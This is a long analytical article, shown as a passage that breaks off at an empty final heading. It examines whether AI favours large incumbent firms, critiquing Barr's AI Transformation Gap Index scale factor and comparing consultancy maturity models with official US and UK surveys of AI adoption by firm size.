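# Firm size, proprietary data and AI transformation: whether large incumbents pull further ahead

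## The argument that AI favours the largest firms

One argument in economics holds that artificial intelligence (AI) is worth more to companies that already lead their industries, so many lagging firms will not catch up, as they hope to, by following an AI transformation framework. Such a framework is a set of stages, scores or steps that a firm uses to plan its reorganisation around AI or rate its progress. Consultancies such as McKinsey and Gartner publish these frameworks, and private equity investors use similar ratings to assess companies.

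*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) scores how close a company has come to the "frontier", the best way of operating that current AI allows in its industry. Barr, an applied AI researcher, warns that mid-sized competitors may stay at a disadvantage even after a successful transformation, because the frontier depends partly on data they cannot replicate.

Barr's warning covers only industries in which AI can do a large share of the work, with banking as the main example. Barr did not observe the disadvantage in any group of mid-sized firms. It follows from a scale factor that Barr included in the index, which raises the estimated value of AI with a company's revenue. The warning therefore depends on whether the scale factor is justified, and most of the support for it has to come from outside the index.

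### What a framework measures

Barr's index is typical of its kind. An analyst scores the company from 0 to 10 on each of six dimensions: the state of its data systems, the automation of its processes, the share of staff who use AI, the automation of recurring decisions, revenue from AI products, and the strength of its AI leadership and controls. On staff use, for example, a company where fewer than 5% of employees use any AI tool gets a 1, and one where more than 70% do, and which tracks their use, gets a 9. The company's overall score is the average of the six, and its transformation gap is the difference between that score and a ceiling for the industry.

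In a transformation programme, a firm, its advisers or a public body moves records, retrains staff and redesigns work. Many firms could score themselves with a framework without ever starting a programme. Barr's warning is about firms that carry out a programme well.

Barr lists the warning about mid-sized competitors among the index's "distributional" implications. The warning concerns which firms collect the gains from AI, and whether a smaller firm can collect them on the same terms as the leader. "Distributional" more often refers to how gains divide among people, but Barr states plainly that the index does not model effects on workers, communities or suppliers.

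### Six premises

Barr's text runs several claims together. Separated out, they are these:

1. Large firms adopt AI sooner than smaller ones and use it more deeply.
2. The gain from AI per unit of output rises with a firm's size, because some of the costs are fixed.
3. A firm's own data improves its AI, and large firms have more data.
4. Smaller rivals cannot obtain an equivalent.
5. The resulting advantage becomes market share, and the extra share enlarges the advantage.
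6. A transformation programme therefore does not close the gap.

The claim that large firms adopt first has the most direct support. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2026), whose members are mostly high-income countries, reports that 52.0% of large firms use AI, compared with 17.4% of small ones. Small firms have historically been slower to adopt new technology. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* attributes this to shortages of capital and expertise and to integration costs that large enterprises absorb more easily. It adds that technology gaps can compound existing differences in resources.

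Those integration costs are also central to the claim about size. The fixed cost of adoption is spending on AI that does not grow with output, such as connecting a model to existing software, redesigning jobs, and writing and enforcing rules for its use. Suppose this cost is $20 million for any firm in an industry. That is 0.1% of sales for a company with $20 billion of sales, and 4% for a company with $500 million. If AI then saves each of them 3% of sales in the first year, the larger company gains 2.9% of sales that year and the smaller one loses 1%.

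Real firms have some choice about how much of this cost to take on. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), a study of large listed US companies, describes a choice between bearing the high fixed costs of data and model training and waiting until general-purpose systems are accurate enough. Waiting weakens the scale argument because the supplier has already paid for the training, but does not remove it because the buyer still has to fit the system into its own work.

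The two claims about data concern proprietary data, meaning records that a firm holds and can keep from others, such as its transactions and customer histories. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, gives the standard version, in which more users generate more data, the data improves the AI, and the better AI attracts more users. Rivals cannot easily copy or buy valuable datasets, so the loop keeps them out and can leave a few firms with most of the market. The essay argues from general principles, without measurements. Its examples of scale and data loops also fit companies that develop AI or run digital platforms much better than companies that only use AI. A regional bank or a parts distributor accumulates records as it grows, but better AI brings it more customers only if they notice the difference and can switch easily.

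One can also accept that data improves a firm's AI but argue that rivals can find an equivalent. A smaller lender might buy credit records, pool its own with those of other lenders, or rent a model that a supplier trained on many lenders' records. If any of these works nearly as well as the large bank's archive, the archive is useful but gives the bank no lasting advantage.

Barr cites 2020 work by the economist David Autor and colleagues to argue that firms with an advantage gain market share. They found that the US industries in which sales were becoming more concentrated also had the fastest productivity growth, and attributed this to "superstar firms" that serve large markets with relatively few workers. The research predates the spread of generative AI, so it makes Barr's argument plausible but does not show that AI has this effect. Barr also concedes that causality could run in either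 direction, since firms may earn high margins because they deploy AI, or deploy AI because high margins let them pay for it.

The conclusion that AI favours the largest firms is a comparison between firms, and it is easy to misread as advice. A mid-sized firm's AI programme can repay its cost several times over and still leave the firm further behind a leader whose own programme repaid more. Managers deciding whether to invest will often find it more useful to compare the programme with doing nothing.

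Several of the same sources also describe effects that favour smaller firms. Zeytoon-Nejad contrasts a "concentration effect", which comes from fixed costs and data, with a "democratization effect", which comes from cheap tools that give small firms abilities only large organisations used to have, and leaves open which is stronger. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), a background note for competition authorities, AI may lower barriers to entry and reduce the minimum efficient scale, the smallest output at which a firm reaches its lowest unit cost. But larger firms are better placed to absorb the upfront costs, which may entrench them. In the OECD's account, the outcome depends on the sector, the firm's capabilities and its access to data and computing power.

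### Concentration, the HHI and markups

Concentration is the share of an industry's sales that its largest firms hold. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures it by adding up the squared percentage shares of every firm in the market. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, a reference page for merger cases, gives the example of a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20%, which has an HHI of 2,600 (900 + 900 + 400 + 400). The index ranges from close to zero, for a market of many small, equal firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. US authorities generally regard a market with an HHI of 1,000 to 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

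If AI helps the two leaders each gain five percentage points at the expense of the two smaller firms, the shares become 35, 35, 15 and 15%, and the HHI rises to 2,900. The combined share of the top two rises from 60% to 70%, but that of the top four stays at 100%, so a study that tracked only the four-firm share would miss the change.

A markup is the price of a product divided by the cost of producing one more unit. If a product sells for $120 and one more unit costs $100 to make, the markup is 1.2. If AI cuts that cost to $90 and the firm keeps its price at $120, its markup rises to 1.33, and customers have no new reason to leave its rivals. If the firm instead lowers its price to $108, its markup stays at 1.2, and the lower price puts pressure on its rivals' sales. A large firm can therefore turn a cost advantage into profit or market share. The claim that the advantage compounds assumes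 that the firm gains market share, or at least that it invests the extra profit in its next round of AI.

### Three gaps

News about a widening AI gap between companies can refer to three things. The adoption gap is the difference in how many firms of each size use AI and how much they use it. The productivity gap is the difference in how much they produce with the same workers and equipment. The market-share gap is the difference in their shares of industry sales.

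Gaps between firms in AI adoption, productivity and market share need not move together. For example, if every mid-sized insurer buys the claims-handling assistant that the market leader uses, the adoption gap closes. But if the leader connects the assistant to decades of its own claims records and settles cases faster as a result, the productivity gap widens. And if most policyholders renew out of habit, market shares hardly change for years.

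*SME AI adoption gap widens*, a briefing from the International Council for Small Business (ICSB), reports that AI adoption rose from 7% to 17.5% among small firms and from 30.4% to 52.1% among large firms between 2023 and 2025. The gap grew by 11 percentage points, even though the small-firm rate rose from under a quarter of the large-firm rate to about a third. Quoting only one of these measures favours one side of the argument.

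*How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that, among publicly listed firms, the largest are the most likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot for organisations, but larger adopters use it less per employee. This supports the opening premise that large firms adopt AI sooner, but not that they use it more deeply.

*The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards* (Capelouto, 2026) reports OpenAI data showing that in June the top tenth of firms by usage consumed 8.3 times as many output tokens (the small chunks of text that a model produces) per user as the median firm, up from 2.6 times in January. But the data ranks firms by usage, not size, so a small software company could be in the top tenth and a huge retailer near the median. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, also cautioned that high token use does not necessarily mean high productivity.

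Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026), in *Digital technology diffusion*, find that firms using AI tend to be more productive than firms that do not. They attribute part of the difference to these firms' skills and digital systems, which matter particularly for AI. A mid-sized firm that buys the same software should therefore not expect to gain the full difference.

*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) models an economy in which firms differ in productivity, set their own markups and must pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. As AI use rises from a low level, the large incumbents that adopt it gain market share. Once use has spread far enough, new and smaller adopters win some of it back, and concentration falls. The model still predicts this reversal when firms can combine AI with their own data. This is a theoretical prediction, but it shows that someone could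 accept the premises about fixed costs and data and still doubt that the leaders' gains will last.

### Which firms are mid-sized

A large incumbent is an established firm among the biggest sellers in its industry, so a builder that dominates its market could still be small by a bank's standards. Barr estimates that a construction company needs $0.5 billion in revenue before it makes sense to train its own models, while an investment bank needs $50 billion.

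"Mid-sized" is harder to define. The official surveys behind the OECD's comparisons class firms with 50 to 249 employees as medium-sized and put all firms with 250 or more in a single band. Barr's example of a firm stuck in the middle is Zions Bancorporation, a regional bank in the western United States with about 10,000 employees and $3.4 billion of revenue, which Barr describes as "too small to fund a proprietary AI platform". By the survey definition, Zions is a large firm, in the same band as JPMorgan Chase, the giant Barr compares it with. It would not appear in the OECD's adoption figures, though, because they leave out financial services.

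A survey in which large firms lead medium-sized ones may be comparing a manufacturer of 400 people with one of 120, so it cannot show whether the firm of 400 is falling behind an industry leader with 200,000. Studies of listed companies focus on much larger firms, and *How Organizations Use AI* cautions that its results do not establish how adoption varies among mid-market firms. Neither kind of source covers companies with a few hundred to several thousand employees well, because surveys group them with the largest firms and data on listed companies leave out the privately held ones.

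## How one transformation framework scores firm size

The scale factor behind Barr's warning about mid-sized firms is easiest to follow in Barr's calculation for Zions, a regional bank.

The calculation covers labour productivity, one of seven areas in which Barr looks for gains. Barr assumes that AI could be worth at most 8% of revenue there, which for Zions is $272 million a year, and multiplies that sum by four fractions. The first is 65%, the share of such a gain that companies typically capture. The second is 38%, which reflects Zions's low scores for automation, staff use and AI leadership. The third is 86%, which reflects Zions's distance from the industry's ceiling, because a company far behind has more easy gains left. The fourth is the scale factor, 0.515 for Zions, which leaves about $30 million a year. With a scale factor of 1, the figure would be $58 million.

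Every term except the scale factor is either proportional to revenue or independent of it. So without the scale factor, two banks with the same scores would gain the same amount per dollar of revenue, whatever their size.

### The scale factor

The firm-size score is 1 / (1 + exp(−2 ln(R/S))), which simplifies to R² / (R² + S²). R is the company's annual revenue, and S is the revenue in its industry below which Barr thinks training one's own models does not pay. A company exactly at this threshold scores 0.5. A company with twice the threshold revenue scores 0.8, one with ten times scores 0.99, and one with a tenth scores 0.01.

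For commercial banks, Barr sets the threshold S at $3.3 billion. JPMorgan Chase, with revenue of $177.6 billion, is at 54 times the threshold and scores 1.00. Zions, with $3.4 billion, is just over it and scores 0.515, which Barr rounds to 0.52.

Barr includes the size factor because of data, using revenue as a proxy for the volume of a company's own transaction records. Barr also relies on the point, from the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, that data does not wear out with use. Barr says the factor also reflects lower unit costs at large firms, but the main calculation sets AI costs at 1.2% of revenue for every company, so large firms pay no less per dollar of sales. The index therefore contains no fixed cost of adoption, although fixed costs are the more familiar reason to expect large firms to have an advantage.

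### Where the thresholds come from

Barr calibrated the thresholds from three sources. The first is the cost of training models, converted into revenue through the amount of data a competitive model would need. The second is studies by McKinsey and Gartner on the revenue above which firms more often report full-scale use of AI. The third is a backtest, which checks the index against past results. Barr reports that companies with more than three times the threshold revenue widened their profit margins, while those with less than half the threshold did not.

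Barr's own tables do not show this pattern. Nine of the ten companies in the backtest have more than three times the threshold revenue listed for them, and none has less than half its threshold. Margins still fell at four of those nine (CVS, Target, UPS and Ford). Barr, however, attributes the results at Target, UPS and Ford to events unrelated to AI.

The paper also gives two thresholds for investment banks, $50 billion in the text and $2 billion in the table used to calculate Goldman Sachs's factor. Goldman gets 1.00 with the lower threshold, but with the higher one its $47.3 billion of revenue would give it 0.47, less than Zions gets.

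Zions is close to its threshold, so its result depends on where Barr sets it. Raising the banking threshold by half would cut Zions's factor from 0.52 to 0.32, and halving the threshold would raise the factor to 0.81. JPMorgan's factor would stay at 1.00 either way. Barr therefore assumes the size advantage, and the six-part score shows no such advantage. Across the fourteen companies Barr scored, the score's rank correlation with revenue is −0.28, which is too weak to distinguish from zero.

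### Owned and rented AI

Rented AI is a model or application that a firm buys from a supplier on terms also open to its rivals. Barr caps the scale factor at 0.65 for any firm that uses only rented AI, reasoning that a supplier's product gives every customer the same capability. The cap applies to Zions because its main AI tools are lending software from nCino, which other banks can also buy.

The cap makes no difference to Zions, though, because its factor is already below 0.65. A bank reaches the cap only at about $4.5 billion of revenue, and the cap lowers the estimated gain only for large firms that rent their AI. Zions loses half of its estimated gain because of its revenue, and would even if it had built all of its AI itself.

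Barr classes JPMorgan's AI as proprietary, but the bank's scorecard lists OpenAI and Anthropic among its suppliers. JPMorgan built its platform, LLM Suite, and has opened it to about 250,000 employees, but at least some of the models behind it come from companies that also sell to other banks. Barr's cap covers only firms that rely exclusively on suppliers, so it does not apply to JPMorgan. If it did, the bank's projected gain would fall by more than a third. The argument for the cap is less clear-cut for JPMorgan, because it assumes that firms choose between owning the training data and renting the model, and JPMorgan seems to do both. Barr does not estimate how much of the bank's gain comes from models trained on its own records.

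### Delay and disruption

The index also estimates how long a company will wait for its gains. A well-prepared company reaches the halfway point after 18 months. For others, Barr divides 18 by c^0.4 × d^0.6, where c is the organisation's capacity for change and d is its data readiness, each with a maximum of 1. Zions scores 0.55 and 0.48, which makes the wait 1.97 times as long, or about 35 months. JPMorgan scores 0.92 and 0.94, which makes it 1.07 times as long, or about 19 months.

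This delay does not depend on revenue. A mid-sized bank with orderly records would wait no longer than JPMorgan, so a good transformation programme could remove this handicap.

Size may still affect the delay indirectly, because Barr bases all the scores on public documents and smaller companies publish less. A company that says little about its AI can therefore score badly whether or not it is behind. Barr estimates that public sources determine 60–75% of the score for a large listed company and 45–60% for one worth $1 billion to $10 billion. Zions scores low on data readiness partly because the bank has not disclosed a move to the cloud. Barr grades most of JPMorgan's evidence A, the best of four grades, and most of Zions's C or D, where D means an absence of evidence.

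A separate disruption score estimates a company's risk from not transforming. It multiplies the company's gap to the ceiling, how fast AI is spreading among its competitors, its lack of protection from competition, and a term that grows as AI improves. JPMorgan scores 0.5 and Zions 2.6. Barr reads the score as the percentage chance per year that the company loses at least one percentage point of market share or 1.5 points of profit margin, which gives Zions a risk of about 5% over two years. Barr nevertheless calls Zions's score "the most consequential number in this analysis".

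The disruption score does not track firm size either. Ford, with revenue of $185 billion, has the highest score of the fourteen companies, 4.8. Wells Fargo, with 24 times the revenue of Zions, scores 2.3. Barr has not yet compared any of these scores with actual market share losses, which would be the most direct test of the warning about mid-sized firms.

### What the index projects for the two banks

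Barr's final output is the increase in a company's market value that AI would bring over five years, after costs.

| | JPMorgan Chase | Zions |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $177.6bn | $3.4bn |
| Score out of 10 | 8.22 | 3.80 |
| Gap to the banking ceiling (9.38) | 1.16 | 5.58 |
| Scale factor | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Delay multiplier | 1.07 | 1.97 |
| Disruption score | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Median projected gain | $44.4bn | $0.88bn |
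| Gain as a share of annual revenue | 25% | 26% |
| Assumed cost | $2.3bn | $38m |
| Gain per dollar of cost | $19 | $23 |

JPMorgan's median gain is 50 times that of Zions, but its revenue is 52 times as large, so the two banks gain about the same relative to revenue. The scale factor favours JPMorgan by almost two to one. Zions's wider gap more than offsets this, because it lets Zions keep 86% of the potential gain, compared with about 33% for JPMorgan.

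Barr concludes that JPMorgan gets more value per dollar spent, but the ranges overlap, at $9.50 to $46 for JPMorgan and $15 to $30 for Zions, and Zions does better at the median. Zions's figures hold in a "transformative scenario only", a condition Barr does not attach to JPMorgan's. If many such programmes fall short of that scenario, the typical result for a bank like Zions would be lower than $0.88 billion. Barr gives no median for the ordinary case, and its worked example confusingly reaches about the same total, $0.90 billion, on what it calls base-case assumptions.

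JPMorgan's projected $44.4 billion is shakier still, because it depends on an assumption about timing. Barr remarks that the formula leaves almost no new value for a company this advanced, because its transformation is already complete. The projection comes from a simulation that instead assumes more advanced companies wait longer for their gains. Under that assumption, nearly half of JPMorgan's gains would still lie ahead, compared with less than 1% under the fixed 18-month starting point used for Zions. JPMorgan therefore pulls ahead in dollars in the simulation, but would gain almost nothing more if the index used the same starting point for it as for Zions.

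Barr estimates Wells Fargo's gain at $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion in a supplementary case study, but the simulation's median is $34.5 billion. Barr explains that the case studies are only illustrations and predate a revision of the industry ceilings. Barr also finds that 94% of the uncertainty in the results comes from two inputs, the price investors would pay for each dollar of a company's earnings and the share of potential gains that companies capture. The capture rates come from published studies of larger firms, and Barr acknowledges that they may not apply to smaller companies, whose processes are often less standardised.

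### The backtest

To test the index, Barr scored ten companies from what they had published by the end of 2021, then compared the scores with the change in their profit margins (before interest, tax and depreciation) over the next two years. The rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched perfectly. The correlation between revenue and the margin change was only 0.19, which Barr takes as a sign that the score is not just a stand-in for size.

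The test covers the six-part score but not the scale factor, and it includes no mid-sized firms. The smallest of the ten firms now has $8 billion of revenue. Barr left out the banks because they do not report comparable margins. He says only that the order of JPMorgan, Wells Fargo and Zions matches the improvement in their cost ratios, and that Goldman Sachs does not fit this pattern.

Even the score's correlation depends heavily on three companies: Palo Alto Networks, Salesforce and ServiceNow. All three sell software or cybersecurity, had the highest scores and widened their margins the most. Among the other seven, the correlation falls to about 0.33, calculated from the paper's rounded margins.

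The 0.19 figure for revenue is also hard to reproduce. Ranking the ten companies by the revenues Barr lists gives a correlation with margin change of about −0.8. Margins rose at all five of the smaller companies and fell at four of the five larger ones. Those revenues are from 2024 and 2025, but the companies' size order would have had to change drastically since 2021 for the correlation to be positive. The paper's only outcome data therefore don't support an advantage of size. They aren't good evidence that AI favours smaller firms either, since software companies had a better two years than car makers and retailers for many reasons.

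Barr acknowledges much of this, describing the backtest as a consistency check that cannot establish cause, because well-managed companies may both adopt AI early and improve their margins anyway. The team that designed the index also chose the 2021 scores after the results were known, and Barr set some of the index's parameters using information from the same period. Barr says a proper test would need at least 100 companies and scores from independent analysts, and calls the main conclusions "theoretical results of the framework's architecture".

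Barr offers the index mainly to private equity investors and publishes its code, so readers can check the assumption about size. Readers can't do this with most transformation frameworks.

### What other frameworks assume about size and data

*AI Transformation Playbook* (Ng, 2018), by Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who led AI groups at Google and Baidu, offers a much simpler scheme of five steps: run pilot projects, build an in-house AI team, train staff broadly, develop a strategy, and work out how to communicate it. Ng wrote the steps mainly for companies with a market value of $500 million to $500 billion. The steps are the same across this thousandfold range, although an in-house team is a modest expense for the largest companies and a large one for the smallest.

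Ng also sold help with the process. Business Insider's *One of the world's most famous computer scientists reveals his 'playbook'* describes Landing AI, where he was chief executive, as a consultancy that helps the largest businesses with AI strategy.

Ng's view of data is more qualified than Barr's. Ng teaches the data feedback loop, a cycle of more users, more data and a better product. Ng's example is a start-up whose machines photographed cabbages as they weeded fields. Because it started collecting early, this small firm had a hard-to-match collection of cabbage pictures by the time a larger company bought it. Ng also warns that more data does not guarantee success. TechTarget reports Ng's example of a healthcare company that spent heavily to buy other companies for their data, then found no meaningful way to use it.

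The Center for Information Systems Research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT CISR) publishes one of the better-known maturity models, which sort companies into stages. Weill, Woerner and Sebastian (2024) drew on a survey of 721 companies from October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Their model has four stages, from early experiments to continuous innovation with AI. Companies in the first two stages performed below their industry's average, and those in the last two performed well above it.

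*Grow Enterprise AI Maturity for Bottom-Line Impact* (Woerner, 2025) updated the model with a survey of 152 companies. A company's stage depends on how effective respondents say AI has been in three areas: operations, customer experience, and work with partners. A company reaches the last stage only if its combined rating is 100%. Companies in that stage had profit margins 9.9 percentage points above their industry's average, and those in the first stage were 15.1 points below. Managers at a profitable company may rate its AI more generously, so high profits could be a cause of a high stage rather than a result.

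The difference in profit between the second and third stages is 2.2 points, compared with 13.7 between the first and second and 9.1 between the third and fourth. These published figures seem to conflict with Woerner's report that the step from the second stage to the third brings the greatest financial benefit. The third stage is, however, where the average company moves above its industry's average.

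MIT CISR doesn't consider size or proprietary data when it assigns the stages, so the model implies that any company can climb them. One of its two case studies helps test Barr's use of revenue as a stand-in for data. Italgas, Europe's largest distributor of natural gas, had revenue of €1.78 billion in 2024, well below that of Zions, but it also had more than seven million smart meters, 23 AI models and a data platform holding over 300 terabytes. Selling some of its AI software to others brought in €3 million that year. A company can have modest revenue and a great deal of data, though Italgas has that data because it leads its industry.

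Member organisations fund MIT CISR. They include PwC and Cognizant, which sell AI services, and JPMorgan Chase, the leader in Barr's index.

The publications of BCG, a consultancy that sells transformation advice, come closest to the claim that leaders pull away. According to BCG's *The Widening AI Value Gap* (2025), 5% of companies are "future-built" and extend their lead by reinvesting what they earn from AI, while 60% get no material value from it. This resembles the compounding advantage in the argument about large incumbents, but BCG groups companies by AI capabilities, not revenue.

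A later BCG study, *AI Talk Is Cheap. Value Creation Is Rare*, tries to avoid relying on companies' own accounts of their progress by scoring listed US companies from the outside. Pidun, Job and colleagues (2026) point out that survey answers are companies' own descriptions of themselves, and that executives tell investors what they think investors want to hear. BCG classes 6% of the companies as leaders. Their total shareholder return over three years, adjusted for industry, was 9.3% above that of the median company. Companies in the tier just below were only 0.6% above the median, and the laggards were 1.7% below it.

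If AI caused that pattern, a mid-sized firm that follows a framework most of the way would gain little for its investors. But the returns cover the three years up to the study, so the leaders' strong results may have come before their heavy use of AI. The study also ranks firms by adoption, not size.

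## How much more large firms use AI

Official surveys sort firms by size, unlike the consultancies' studies of AI leaders. AI use is more common among large firms in all the official surveys, but the gap varies widely with the question asked and the size classes used. Few of the figures cover mid-sized firms.

### The official figures

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million businesses and asks whether each has used AI in the past two weeks. The Bureau added more detailed AI questions for the winter of 2025–26. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. In the regular survey, the share of firms using AI was 19.8% by late April. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the Bureau's largest size class, it was 35.3%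 in late March.

The 18% figure counts every firm equally, whatever its size. When Bonney and colleagues weight firms by employment, the figure rises to 32%, which means that the 18% of firms using AI employ 32% of workers, not that 32% of workers use AI. The average firm using AI is therefore about twice the size of the average firm that doesn't. Rates are highest among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, where 50–60% use AI.

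In June 2026, 49% of British firms with 250 or more employees reported using AI, compared with 28% of those with fewer than 10, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). ONS gives firms a list of AI technologies and counts a firm as a user if it ticks any of them. The survey leaves out finance and insurance, so the 49% may be too low for large firms as a whole.

The UK government has also run two telephone surveys. For *AI Adoption Research* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveyed 3,500 businesses with at least five employees between February and May 2025. It found that 14% of the smallest businesses used AI, compared with 23% of mid-sized businesses (usually 50 to 249 employees in UK statistics) and 36% of large ones. The rate for mid-sized businesses was therefore closer to that of the smallest businesses than to that of large ones.

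The second survey, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), drew on 3,503 interviews between January and April 2026. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that 32% of all businesses and 52% of "larger" ones now use AI.

| Survey | Fieldwork | All firms covered | Largest firms | Gap in points | Ratio |
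|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | March–April 2026 | 19.8% | 35.3% | 15.5 | 1.8 |
| ONS (10 or more employees) | June 2026 | 35% | 49% | 14 | 1.4 |
| DSIT | February–May 2025 | 16% | 36% | 20 | 2.3 |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | January–April 2026 | 32% | 52% | 20 | 1.6 |

A large firm is thus between 1.4 and 2.3 times as likely to use AI as the average firm. Comparisons with small firms alone give larger ratios, such as the threefold difference in the OECD's figures.

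### What counts as a user

Part of this gap arises because a firm counts as an AI user if even one of its teams uses AI, and larger firms have more teams. Suppose that every team of ten people, in any firm, independently has a 5% chance of using AI. The chance that at least one team uses it is then 5% in a firm of 10 people, 40% in a firm of 100 and 72% in a firm of 250, even though the large firms use AI no more intensively than the small ones.

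The wording of the question also affects the figures. Until October 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and 10% said yes in the last round. From November it asked about any business function, and the figure was about 18%. Joined together, the two series show adoption almost doubling in a few weeks, when little had changed inside the firms. The new wording may have raised the figure most for large firms, because they are more likely to have separate marketing, legal and personnel departments that the old question left out.

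A third difficulty is that survey results depend on who answers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI, almost four times the Census Bureau's rate. It also found higher use at younger firms, which tend to be small, so size alone doesn't explain its results. DSIT's interviewers asked for the person in charge of technology, who may not know how staff use AI through their own accounts. ONS found that 55% of British employees use AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses report using it.

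Bonney and colleagues asked about this informal use separately. Workers used AI in 23% of US firms, sometimes without the firm having adopted it, while the firm itself used AI in 18%. Weighting by employment raises these figures to 41% and 32%, about the same proportional increase, so informal use seems to lean towards larger firms about as much as official use does. If small firms were catching up through their staff's own chatbot accounts, informal use should lean towards larger firms less.

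*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports two commercial figures alongside the Census ones: nearly nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's survey say their organisation regularly uses AI, and 55.9% of US businesses in the records of Ramp, a payments company, paid for an AI product in September 2026. None of these rates is wrong, but they measure different things, so comparing a large-firm rate from one source with a small-firm rate from another would be misleading.

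### How deeply firms use it

The argument for large incumbents needs them to use AI more deeply, as well as more often. The evidence for that is much weaker.

In June 2026 ONS began asking firms that use AI how extensively they use it. Among users with fewer than 10 employees, 17% answered "extensively", compared with 9% of users with 250 or more. Multiplying these shares by the adoption rates shows that a little under 5% of all firms in the smallest class use AI extensively and a little over 4% in the largest, so large firms have no lead on this measure.

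The comparison is rough. Two people using AI may count as extensive use in a four-person design studio, while a company of 5,000 would need many more. Large firms were also much more likely to say they did not know. ONS describes the results as early indications.

Other measures suggest that AI use is still shallow in most firms, whatever their size. British businesses with at least 10 employees that use AI have an average of 1.6 types of the technology, up from 1.4 in late 2023. Among US firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 65% of firms whose workers use it limit it to three or fewer tasks. DSIT found that, on average, 30% of staff used AI in businesses that had adopted it. According to Ingham, only 14% of businesses in the 2026 survey rated their AI tools as highly or critically important to their operations.

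Bonney and colleagues do find that firms that have spread AI more widely perform better, though this is only a correlation.

### Differences among listed companies

*How Organizations Use AI* can distinguish a regional firm from a national leader, unlike surveys that group together all firms with 250 or more employees, because it covers listed US companies and uses data from OpenAI's own records. Three of its five authors work at OpenAI, and the other two, from Columbia and Wharton, were paid contractors.

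The researchers counted a company as an adopter if it opened a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace between January 2024 and March 2026. They matched those workspaces to financial records, which gave them 417 adopters with usage data and 11,784 non-adopters. The median adopter had revenue of $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, compared with $210 million and 424 employees for the median non-adopter. The Census Bureau would put both in the same size class because both have more than 250 employees.

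Among companies in the same broad industry, those with ten times the revenue of others were estimated to be about 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt AI in a given year. The increase was steepest among the largest companies. Those in the top quarter of their industry by revenue were 7.2 points more likely to adopt than the rest, and those in the top 5% were 11.3 points more likely than the other 95%.

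Combining the two results suggests that industry leaders are ahead even of other big companies. The top 5% of firms were roughly 12 points more likely to adopt AI than the bottom three-quarters, while the next 20% were only about 6 points more likely. This calculation ignores the statistical controls.

The percentage-point differences are probably too small. To avoid disclosing the scale of OpenAI's business, the researchers kept only a random sample of the adopters but kept the non-adopters. That makes adoption look rarer than it is and shrinks the differences between groups. The non-adopters also include companies that use a competitor's product.

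Among companies that had adopted, the relationship with size reversed. Companies with more employees had fewer messages, active users and output tokens per employee. A company with ten times the employees of another produced only about twice as many output tokens in total, or about a fifth as many per employee. The share of its staff active in a given week was also at least seven percentage points lower.

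But the number of messages per active user hardly varied with company size. Large companies used the product less per employee because a smaller share of their staff used it.

The study's data exclude applications that companies build themselves and access to OpenAI's models through its programming interface. JPMorgan's LLM Suite, for example, would not count as ChatGPT Enterprise use however many employees relied on it. The largest companies are the most able to build such systems, so the study probably understates how intensively they use AI, though its figures can't be used to estimate by how much.

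The study does suggest that use at these companies spread beyond a single team. Six months after the average organisation adopted, engineers and technical staff made up 11% of weekly users, executives 9%, and finance and marketing about 5% each. Job titles were incomplete and department sizes were unknown, so these shares show that use was spread out but not which departments used AI most.

Heavy AI use was more closely associated with better company results than with company size. Companies that used AI most heavily, measured by output per employee, tended to have higher revenue and market value per employee, even after the researchers adjusted for industry and size. The researchers caution against inferring causation from such patterns.

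### Deep use in the S&P 500

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* tries to measure how deeply AI is used in a sample of large companies, with a median of about 20,000 employees. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to score each company from 1 to 5, based on the passages about AI in its annual report to the US securities regulator. A 1 means no sign of current use, a 4 means AI is in production and the company expects savings or revenue from it, and a 5 means AI is central to strategy and embedded across the business.

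In 2025, 21% of the companies scored 4 or 5, up from 5% in 2022. The 11% that scored 5 were about two-thirds technology companies and included no banks. About 85% of banks scored 3, meaning they used AI in some products or processes but did not yet stress its financial effects. These scores suggest much less progress in banking than Barr's assessment, which described JPMorgan's transformation as nearly complete.

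Outside the technology sector, average headcount was about the same at every score. Among technology companies, those scoring 5 had roughly three times as many employees as those scoring 1. But many of the big technology companies sell AI, so their lead is weak evidence about whether a large insurer gets further with AI than a smaller one.

The researchers also report that technology companies that used AI most deeply had about 36% more staff, and suggest that larger firms adopt earlier. But that estimate compares each company with itself in other years, so it shows that technology companies grew as their scores rose. This could happen even if size had no influence on which firms adopted first.

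Annual reports are an imperfect guide to how much a company uses AI. Best Buy scored 2 in 2024 partly for training shop staff to sell products with AI in them, and a company that uses AI heavily but writes little about it would score low. Still, by industry, the scores correlate fairly well with other data, at 0.76 with the Census Bureau's survey and 0.87 with Ramp's payments data for 2025.

Larger listed companies are therefore more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, even outside the technology sector. But among non-technology companies in the S&P 500, size does not clearly predict deep use of AI, so a company with 20,000 employees may be as likely to use it deeply as one with 200,000.

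### Whether the gap is growing

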